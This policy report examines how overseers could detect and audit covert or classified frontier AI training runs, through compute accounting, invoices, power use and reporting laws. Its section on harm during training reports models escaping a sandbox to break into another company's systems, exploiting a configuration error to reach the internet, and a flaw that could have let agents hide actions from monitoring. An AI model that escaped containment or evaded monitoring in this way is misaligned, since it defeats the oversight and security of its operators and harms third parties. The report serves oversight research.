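# Audit Trails and Compute Reporting for Covert or Classified Frontier AI Training

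## What a covert or classified training run is

Training is the stage at which computers use a very large body of data to calculate the numbers (the "weights") that make up an AI model. Developers call one such computation a training run, and the term also covers later computation that develops an existing model further. A company usually makes a large run public eventually by releasing the model. A government could instead train a model under the secrecy that protects its intelligence and weapons work, or pay a company to do it, and a company could train one without telling anyone. An overseer, meaning anyone entitled to review a run (such as a legislature's committee, an inspector general, an auditor, a court or a treaty inspector), might then have to learn of the run from the evidence it left behind. That evidence is useful when it forms an audit trail, a set of linked records from which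 an outsider can reconstruct what the operator bought, ran, decided and produced.

A classified run is protected by official secrecy, but at least some authorised overseers know about it. The operator of a covert run conceals it from people entitled to review it. A run can be both, for example if an agency tells its inspector general about a classified run but conceals it from a committee that has a right to know.

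### Compute and classification

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP. People write these totals as powers of ten, such as 10²⁶ (a one followed by 26 zeros). Ordinary processors are far too slow for runs this large, so developers use specialised AI chips, the best known of which is Nvidia's H100. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock of them into H100-equivalents. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Data centres are the buildings that house the chips and supply them with power, cooling and fast connections to one another.

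Classification is formal government secrecy. US officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the harm its release could do, and people may see it only if they have clearance at that level and need it for their work. Nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, Restricted Data, and special access programmes limit access more tightly than their classification level alone requires. Agencies store and analyse classified intelligence in sealed rooms called SCIFs (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities), as Constantin explains in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (2026), and a cloud company that wants this business has to put its machines inside accredited facilities. According to Constantin, clearance holds such projects back more than chip supply does.

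### Who does not know

Secrecy always has a direction, and four cases differ in who is on the wrong side of it.

An agency may train a model itself, on machines it controls. The public, most legislators and nearly everyone in the rest of government then do not know about the training. Cleared overseers can in principle see everything, provided they know there is something to ask about. Computing environments suitable for such training now exist. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA (2026), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, announced the first cloud environment with enterprise authorisation to process Secret/Restricted Data. NNSA set it up with Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, and will use it for its part of the Genesis Mission, a national programme of AI for scientific discovery. NNSA lists simulation, digital engineering and data analytics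 among the uses, but does not mention training a model.

When a contractor trains a model for an agency, more people know about the run and more organisations hold its records. The agency knows about the run, but the company's uncleared staff, its shareholders and civilian regulators may not. Amazon now lets defence contractors run their own classified workloads on its infrastructure, and it gives training models on sensitive operational information as a reason to do so. Northrop Grumman is the first to deploy. The agency would hold the contract, the contractor the model and Amazon some of the machine logs, so an overseer who visited only one of them would see only part of the records. Outsiders see even less, and they see it late. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept, a US news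 outlet, obtained through a records lawsuit. The papers concern deals of July 2025, worth up to $200 million each, under which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build prototypes for the military. Fourteen months after the deals were signed, many pages were heavily redacted, and The Intercept had a contract covering deployment on classified networks for only one of the four companies, OpenAI.

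A company can also train a model for its own purposes without disclosing it. Commercial confidentiality then keeps the run secret, as classification would, except that the government doesn't know about it either. Not telling the public is common and usually lawful. The run becomes covert only when someone has a right to know about it, for example under a law that requires developers to report runs above a set size.

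A state may also hide a run from its treaty partners, in which case its own legislature and auditors may know all about the run while foreign inspectors do not. This case is still hypothetical. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine possible future agreements between states and assume that a violator would have a state's money and skill. They expect such a state to evade a ban on large runs by spreading the training over many modest, networked sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Partly for this reason, they would rather have inspectors track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres.

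### What is publicly known of classified training

The clearest public sign that a government means to train large models on classified material came in March 2026, when MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models on classified networks could until then use secret documents to answer questions but could not be trained on them. Earlier training contracts had covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data.

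Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be paired with the classified data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials first wanted to test how well models did after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would end up in the model's weights, so officials would presumably have to guard the finished model as closely as the documents.

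Public activity since then has mostly been deployment and construction. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their models on its classified networks, as Martin reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026). In July CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the contractor Leidos announced that CoreWeave plans to offer computing in SCIF-accredited data centres for both training and running models. In August Amazon and Nvidia set out plans for 100,000 AI chips on secure infrastructure for US government work at Impact Level 6 and above, the level at which the Pentagon allows cloud systems to hold Secret data.

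In September, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted Under Secretary Emil Michael's estimate that about 90% of the military's classified use had moved from Anthropic's models to other vendors'. The Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Michael concluded that the Pentagon should keep several commercial suppliers, which suggests that any classified training will at first look like the contractor case. The Pentagon has also given its staff ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* describes as custom variants of the commercial models. These variants are weak evidence of training on classified data, because Vincent describes GenAI.mil, the portal that carries them, as an unclassified tool.

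None of these reports describes the training that officials discussed in March as having started. This is weak evidence that it hasn't, because an agency has no reason to announce the start, and the plan became public only because an official talked to a reporter.

The March plan would involve training on secret data, but the programme itself is not secret, because newspapers have reported on it. An agency could do the reverse and train a model entirely on public web text at a site unknown to any oversight committee. The two kinds of training also differ in scale. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, describes specialising a finished model by fine-tuning it first on unclassified military text and then on classified libraries inside a system with no internet connection. Such fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computation used to train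 the original model. An overseer who monitors only computing use might therefore detect the large run on public text but miss the small one on secret data.

### An example run

An invented run will serve as the example from here on. Its operator performs 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days on H100 chips at 40% utilisation. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that goes into useful work; the rest is lost to waiting for data, to traffic between chips and to faults. An H100's top speed is about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. The rest is multiplication and division:

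- Useful speed of one chip: 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second.
- Length of the run: 90 × 24 × 3,600 ≈ 7.78 million seconds.
- Work done by one chip: 3.96 × 10¹⁴ × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.08 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- Chips needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (3.08 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,500.
- Chip-hours: 32,500 × 90 × 24 ≈ 70 million.
- Power: 32,500 × 1.3 kilowatts ≈ 42 megawatts.

The 1.3 kilowatts allowed for each chip cover the chip itself, which draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, the network and the cooling. Over 90 days the site would use about 91 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

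Chip-hours are harder to disguise than the number of chips or the power they draw. An operator could use half the chips for twice as long, so that the site drew only 21 megawatts and attracted less notice, but the run would still take 70 million chip-hours. That total changes only with the speed of the chips and their utilisation. At 30% utilisation, the run would need about 94 million. Chip-hours are therefore a more natural unit than chips or megawatts for checking what a group of machines has done.

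The example is large by 2026 standards but not extreme. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the example. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace held, the largest run of mid-2026 took about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 25 times the example. That figure is an extrapolation, and developers seldom publish the real ones.

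Data center capacity has also grown. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated in December 2025 that the largest site could complete over 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, and expected one site to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The example run equals about five of those, so the largest site of late 2025 had the raw capacity to complete it in roughly a week. The 100,000 chips that Amazon and Nvidia plan for classified work could finish it in 29 days at H100 speeds, and newer chips are faster.

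### Traces that can contradict one another

A run of this size leaves evidence in several places. The operator may have to file a report of it. Engineers keep logs and saved copies of the model, and managers keep minutes and approvals. The spending appears in a budget line, a contract or an invoice. A supplier sells the chips, which would fill about 4,000 eight-chip servers, or a cloud provider rents out the computing time. The electricity supplier meters the 42 megawatts that the machines draw continuously for three months.

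A determined operator can falsify or withhold any one of these traces without much difficulty, and an operator who writes both the report and the logs can make them agree. Keeping records in agreement is hard when outsiders made some of them for their own purposes. Suppose an auditor who checks any one trace would catch a lie half the time. An auditor who checks four traces with unrelated weaknesses would miss the lie about one time in sixteen, but would still miss it half the time if clerks had copied all four from the same log.

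Suppose the operator of the example site declares 30 million chip-hours of work for the quarter. The seller's invoices are for 32,500 chips, and the electricity bill fits chips that ran at full load throughout, which implies 70 million chip-hours. Idle time and maintenance might explain a little of the gap, but with electricity use that high, most of the missing 40 million would be unexplained compute. Comparing what the chips could have done with what the operator says they did is called compute accounting. In Scher and Thiergart's version, a data centre keeps a register of its work, lets a verifier check the entries, and then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. An overseer who finds a mismatch can't tell from it alone which record is false, but can use it to put a specific question to specific people.

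*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases a scheme on this principle, for rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months. It proposes six largely independent layers of checking: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors for physical signs such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own and would make up for weak points in the others, but much of this does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need the least preparation, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear.

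### Correctness and completeness

An overseer who receives a declaration needs to find out whether it is correct, meaning that its contents are true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Suppose an agency with two data centres declares a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at one of them and gives the right size, dates and data. An auditor could check every line against the logs and find no errors, but the declaration would still be badly incomplete if the example run was taking place at the other site.

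To test whether a declaration is correct, the auditor checks it against the machines, payments and files that ought to match it. To test whether the declarations are complete, the auditor starts with a list of machines and payments that the agency did not draw up, and looks for the declaration each belongs to. Full access to a programme's files is enough to establish correctness but does little to establish completeness, because a file on one run need not mention any other.

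Baker and colleagues make the same division between declared and undeclared uses of compute, and they split the undeclared uses into two kinds. To rule out both, a verifier must show that the work of known data centres is fully accounted for and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Compute accounting can deal only with the known sites, so finding the others is the purpose of Scher and Thiergart's proposal to follow the chips from the factory. For the example run, that would mean finding 32,500 chips, whether in one building drawing 42 megawatts or in six or seven drawing about 6.5 megawatts each.

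## How secret AI training differs from other secret research

Governments have kept large research programmes secret before, and what outsiders noticed depended mostly on what the work needed and produced. The table compares AI training with four older kinds of secret work. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. American contractors developed stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, in the 1970s and 1980s. The codebreaking example is Britain's wartime centre at Bletchley Park. In secret biodefence, a government handles or imitates germ weapons to learn how to defend against them.

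| | Manhattan Project | Stealth aircraft | Codebreaking | Secret biodefence | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | Uranium ore; purpose-built plants | Specialist defence contractors | Intercepted messages; custom machines | Ordinary laboratory suppliers; guarded germ stocks | Commercial chips from very few makers; public or secret data |
| Physical footprint | New towns and factories | A factory and a remote airfield | Offices, aerials, computers | A few rooms | Data centres drawing tens of megawatts or more |
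| People | About 129,000 at peak | Thousands | Nearly 10,000 at Bletchley Park | A handful to hundreds | Perhaps hundreds, and falling |
| Visible tests | A nuclear explosion | Flights | None | Usually none | None |
| Output | Bombs | Aircraft | Readable messages and methods | Knowledge and samples | A file of weights |
| When harm can arise | In production and in use | In test flights and in use | In use | From the first live sample | From training onwards |

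Testing exposes secret hardware more often than anything else does. The US Air Force did not acknowledge Lockheed's F-117 stealth aircraft until 1988, but pilots had been flying it since 1981. In 1986 one crashed in a California national forest, and the Air Force had to seal off the site. Testing an AI model is less visible because developers give it tasks inside a building. Codebreakers also work indoors, and Britain kept Bletchley Park's achievement from the public until the 1970s, although thousands of people had worked there.

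A small team may need little to do secret biodefence research. In the late 1990s, a Pentagon project called Bacchus bought commercial equipment and set up a small plant in Nevada that could have made anthrax. The aim was to find out whether terrorists could build such a plant unnoticed, so the team made harmless bacteria instead. The public learned of the project from a newspaper in 2001.

### What makes AI training easier to trace

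A team like the one in Nevada can choose among many suppliers of tanks and pumps. But the operator of the example run needs 32,500 AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips for Nvidia and a few other designers. An order of that size leaves records at companies outside the secret project. A state with its own chip industry, like the one China is building, could keep more of those records from foreigners.

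The power use is also hard to hide. The example site's 42 megawatts would supply roughly 35,000 American homes, so the electricity company has to plan for the load, and the site has to remove the heat. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which discusses what a Manhattan Project for AI would require, describes foreign spies studying a facility's power use and electromagnetic emissions to learn about the models inside. An inspector could use some of the same signals to check whether the machines were in use.

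During the Manhattan Project, the Army could move scientists to Los Alamos and control their mail. Dean Ball, a policy researcher quoted by AI Frontiers, expects that top AI engineers would join a startup if the government told them to live in rural North Dakota. A secret programme would therefore probably have to rely on companies for staff as well as machines, either by hiring from them or by working through them. Other employees at those companies would notice who had left and which projects had gone quiet.

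Strict security also creates records. After Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013, the National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data and ran independent audits for breaches of security rules. Officials introduced these measures to catch disloyal staff, but a cleared overseer could use the approvals and entry logs to work out who had handled a model and when.

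### What makes it harder

The Manhattan Project built reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium. But AI chips can train a secret model one month and answer customers' questions the next, and the building looks the same from outside. The invoice and electricity bill can show how much work the example site did, but not what the work was.

A trained model is easy to move. One with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. AI Frontiers notes that copying is trivial for someone with unrestricted access to the file. An agency that hands over or deletes a model may still have another copy, and the training site may have no output left from the run.

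Fewer people also need to know about secret AI training. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research institute RAND, told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI laboratory doesn't require direct access to a leading model's weights, so the tightest rules would apply only to small groups. AI systems are also taking over some of the remaining work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave AI agents much of the job of finding holes in its training environments, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Each task that agents take over leaves fewer people who could blow the whistle or answer an inspector's questions.

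Finally, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until its developers have trained and tested it. Developers can tell a committee how large a run will be, but they can say much less about the resulting model's abilities than an aircraft designer can say about how far a plane should fly. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, says that any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, should need structured safety documentation to continue. It also acknowledges that such documents are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. An overseer who approves a run from its description therefore can't treat the approval as final.

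### Senator Truman and the plant at Pasco

The Manhattan Project was too big to hide completely, and a Senate committee came across it. The committee, which Senator Harry Truman had chaired since 1941, investigated waste and corruption in defence work. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, it began asking in June 1943 about land the government was acquiring near Pasco, Washington, for the Hanford works. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had Secretary of War Henry Stimson ask Truman to leave the site out of his investigations. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it.

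The Atomic Heritage Foundation says the inquiry began instead when Truman noticed millions of dollars going to something labelled "Expediting Production", with no further explanation, and that he dropped the matter when Stimson told him it was secret. The Department of Energy's version is more precise about time and place and draws on the Army's official history, so it is probably the better guide to what prompted the inquiry. The committee could easily have started with the land and then moved on to the money.

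Congress remained curious after Stimson's request. In a memo written while the project was still secret, Patterson (1945) said members were growing restless about its size and cost, and about being unable to learn anything official about it. They had heard of trouble recruiting workers, expensive housing and great waste. Patterson also recalled that the Truman Committee had once decided to visit Pasco, but that the War Department had refused. Truman did not know that the project existed until he became president in April 1945.

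The committee had good evidence that something large was going on, but it accepted an assurance from Stimson, who was responsible for the work. No cleared colleague of Truman's could inspect Pasco for the committee and report whether the money was well spent. A senator today might start from a chip order or a power contract, since the example run needs no new town or large construction workforce. Stimson's answer would end that senator's inquiry just as easily, unless the law gave someone a right to see more.

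### Harm before anyone uses the model

A biological weapon can endanger the public while it is still being developed, whereas Truman could assume that an unfinished atomic bomb was not yet dangerous to them. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat for years.

The assumption failed for AI in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that a research model the company was training gained limited internet access on 20 September, and that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that the model had exploited a configuration error. The model, whose environment was supposed to have no internet access, used the connection to reach another company's chatbot.

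Reaching a chatbot is a minor harm, but an incident in July was worse. OpenAI was testing a group of models internally when they used a software flaw to escape their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to hold them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then removed many of the connections between its training environments and the outside, but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that when OpenAI's agents later attacked those remaining services, they found weaknesses in almost every one that gave limited internet access. The channel that carries a run's logs out may therefore also give the model a way out, which is a problem for anyone who wants good records of the run.

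The logs can also have gaps. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Indian Express. An overseer who finds entries missing from a training log now has to consider that the model may have caused the gap without the operator's knowledge.

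OpenAI had already accepted in principle that development itself can be dangerous. Since April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* has required safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Anthropic takes a similar view. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate risk.

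A classified data centre with no internet connection would block the route that the September model took. But OpenAI also thought its environment was closed, and a classified site may be connected to military or intelligence networks more sensitive than the public web. If review starts only when an agency asks to use a model, overseers will miss the period in which these accidents happened. The public heard about OpenAI's incidents because the company published them, which the operator of a classified run might not be allowed to do.

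### Compartments and trained models

Agencies divide their secrets into compartments, each with its own cleared staff, so that one careless or disloyal person can reveal only a little. Training a single model on many compartments undoes this division. Each training document slightly changes a shared set of weights. No part of the weights corresponds neatly to one document, and the weights carry no classification marks, so the agency has no reliable way to give a user with partial clearance access to only part of the model.

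In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and should not read secret agents' reports on Chinese military technology. If the analyst's AI assistant had been trained on those reports, the analyst could ask it for the agents' real names. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls this a Catch-22, because if you "feed it enough, it knows too much", but with less material it can't do its job.

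Suppose an agency trains a model on files from ten compartments. Each compartment has 500 cleared staff, but only eight people are cleared for all ten. If the agency requires users to have clearance for everything in the training data, only those eight can lawfully use the model. An inspector cleared for nine compartments would have no right to query it. The agency could keep the compartments separate by training ten models, but none of them could connect facts from different compartments, which is much of the reason for training on all the files together.

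The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the documents stay outside the model. The agency converts them into a searchable library for each group of users. When an analyst asks a question, the system searches only the library that analyst may use and passes the relevant text to a commercial model on a secure server. The model answers from that text, and its weights don't change. If an analyst with access only to the Iraq library asks about China, the model can't draw on secret documents about China, because that library doesn't contain them.

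Retrieval is easier to audit in one respect, because each document keeps its label and the system can record who used it. But German notes that secure systems often delete the questions and answers when a session ends. This protects the secrets but can also destroy the record an investigator would later need. The Pentagon's March 2026 plan to train models on classified data would give up the separation that retrieval preserves, so someone would have to decide before the training run which compartments to combine.

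### Could the law make AI research "born secret"?

Ordinary classification requires an official's decision, and the government must own or control the information. Restricted Data, the nuclear category, requires neither. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, applies the category to all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Under this "born secret" doctrine, data is restricted from the moment someone creates it until officials declassify it. As worded, the Act covers even a bomb design that a private citizen works out from library books.

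Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the Act a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research. They liken chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. Nuclear history gives their comparison some support. Before the government imposed any secrecy, physicists led by Leo Szilard chose to withhold results, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it, so withholding that one result may have set back Germany's whole programme. However, the basic science of the bomb was already public by then, as much AI research is now.

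The main legal obstacle to restricting the publication of AI research is the First Amendment. Mark and Scher reason that it covers academic research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. A rule that stops researchers from publishing is then a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That is difficult to show for AI research when even the developers can't say in advance what a method will produce.

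Weights may be easier to restrict than papers. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, partly because courts have distinguished between code that communicates ideas to people and code that only instructs a machine. The leading case, which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought over his encryption program in the 1990s, left no binding precedent. The nuclear doctrine has also barely been tested in court. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no higher court ruled on the question.

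Under a born-secret rule, a company's undisclosed training run could become an official secret as soon as it produced restricted research, even if no agency had ordered the run. Journalists, shareholders and uncleared regulators could then lose lawful access to the records that would expose it. Any such law would need a separate way to report runs to cleared reviewers, or it would also shield covert developers from oversight.

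### Where the nuclear analogy breaks

States have more experience of checking one another's secret programmes in nuclear arms control than in any other field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the six-layer scheme's lead author, finds that inspectors of nuclear arms and AI training would share several tasks. Both would have to monitor companies as well as governments, protect secrets, outwit well-funded cheats and track items with peaceful uses across a whole country. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. For example, nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, so they could conceivably agree to disclose data centres too. His conclusion depends on secure methods of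 inspecting chips, which had not yet been developed.

By Baker's count, the strongest version of each main type of nuclear inspection system has had no known major failure. But an older system, which concentrated on the sites that states had declared, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments strengthened the system afterwards. This part of the analogy applies well to AI, because an inspector who visits only declared data centres would also miss undeclared ones.

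Secret AI training leaves less physical evidence than secret nuclear work. A network of about 300 stations monitors for the shock waves of nuclear tests and samples the air for radioactive particles, but a model's first successful test produces no similar signal outside the building. Uranium also leaves residue. In 2003, inspectors in Iran found enriched uranium particles in a workshop that the operator had renovated before letting them in. Chips used for a forbidden training run carry no comparable contamination, and the operator can wipe their memory and return them to ordinary work.

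Nuclear limits are also fairly stable because they depend on physics. International inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough that someone could make a bomb, and they can check a plant's material records against that figure. The computing needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve, so Baker suggests that any threshold would need regular updating. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP might be worth reporting one year, and a much smaller run might produce an equally capable model a few years later.

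The difference is even greater in what inspectors can take away. Removing eight kilograms of plutonium reduces a state's stock by that amount, but a state that surrenders a file of model weights may still have a copy. Inspectors who seal the data centre where the state trained the model can't prevent it from running that copy on a much smaller group of chips somewhere else.

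## What developers and agencies must report about training compute

A compute report is a developer's statement to an authority about a training run above a set size. A rule that requires one must specify who files it, what triggers the duty, when the report is due, what it contains and who receives it. Most rules use the number of operations as the trigger, but legislators have also proposed using the power a site draws or the money spent. Timing matters especially for a secret run because, if the duty began only with the model's release, the operator could finish training without telling anyone. The operator of the example run chooses its chips and schedule before the first day, so it could report the planned 10²⁶ FLOP months ahead.

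An overseer can check even a false report against invoices and electricity bills. Where the law requires a report, an operator who doesn't file one has broken the law, regardless of what the model can do.

### The federal duty of 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the first American duty to report large AI training runs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the government about any planned or ongoing training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to describe how they protected the run and the weights, and hand over the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired a cluster of connected chips with a theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre had to report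 its location and total computing power.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. Companies would have declared any run or cluster over the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The department expected at most about 15 companies to qualify. The order put the duty to report training on "companies", so an agency that trained a model itself would not have had to report it, but a contractor ordinarily would have.

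President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), before Commerce had finished the rule. The Defense Production Act remains in force, and *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) still treats it as a way to compel developers to cooperate, but nobody has used it to restore the reports. Congress has not replaced the requirement either, and *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (Slaughter and May, 2026) confirms that the United States has no single, comprehensive federal law on AI. A developer can therefore begin a training run of any size without a general federal duty to report it.

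### State and European rules

The main American rule now in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish a report on each such model when they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

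The number of operations in a training run determines who must report, but none of these documents has to state that number. An overseer with an electricity bill for 91 gigawatt-hours would therefore find no compute figure in a Californian filing to compare it with.

California's Act has two exceptions that matter for government work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a company's summary could omit risks from an agency's lawful use of a model. The Act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a classified contract could create such a conflict, and state officials might never learn that a company had relied on this exception.

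New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in early 2026 to follow California's Act closely, with the same training compute and revenue thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Neither law would bind a federal agency, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations.

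The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and requires more. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The example run would cross it on the ninth day, but its operator would know in advance from the plan. The provider must also keep technical documents that record the computation, training time and energy used, and must show them to the EU's AI Office on request. An auditor could check those three figures against one another and against the power company's records.

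The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. The exemption refers to systems, whereas the compute threshold applies to models. This difference probably matters little in practice, because the rules on models bind companies that put a model on the European market, and a defence ministry that trains one for itself doesn't do that. The word "exclusively" limits what a contractor can hide. If a company sells a model to the public and also adapts it for an army, only the military version is exempt.

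### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

Federal review of frontier models is currently voluntary and happens shortly before release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark (a standard test) of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a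 mandatory licence.

The order does not specify an amount of compute. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the model will face review. Developers cannot predict this if the test is secret and can be run only on a finished or nearly finished model. She points out that export controls have long combined published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment.

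The procedure is also secret. The White House finalised its framework in August but has not released it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News), and a lawsuit over it has followed. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Some of its contents have leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition. It appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, rather than early versions.

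The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework would have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. Classified government training runs fall outside the framework because it is an arrangement between private developers and the government. If the NSA trained a model itself, its own director would decide whether the model was covered, and no outside body would be entitled to test it.

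### The undisclosed-models loophole

A company that doesn't plan to release a model has no release date to count back 30 days from. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". The institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones. The gap can be longer for a particular model. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and the institute says the government cannot see its work.

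Compulsory measures can have the same gap. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from using the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order reportedly named only those two models, so a foreign employee could still have used a more capable successor. Some reports suggest that such a model finished training later that month.

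Executive Order 14409 does let developers ask whether "model(s) under development" are covered. The America First Policy Institute finds it unclear whether that would involve any government access or testing during development, and it proposes three remedies:

- Agencies could interpret the voluntary framework to include undisclosed models. A company would give access as soon as a model matched or beat its own best on the classified benchmark.
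- The President could require leading companies to submit such models at the same point.
- Companies could report regularly, for instance monthly, on the benchmark scores of their undisclosed models and the computing power devoted to running them. This could be voluntary or compulsory.

The first is the quickest and the weakest, since a company could still refuse. The second would need a firmer legal basis than an executive order because, as De Mooy notes, a president can't create mandatory rules by order without powers Congress already granted. The third is closest to a compute report, but it covers the computing used to run finished models, so an overseer would learn little from it about a training run still in progress.

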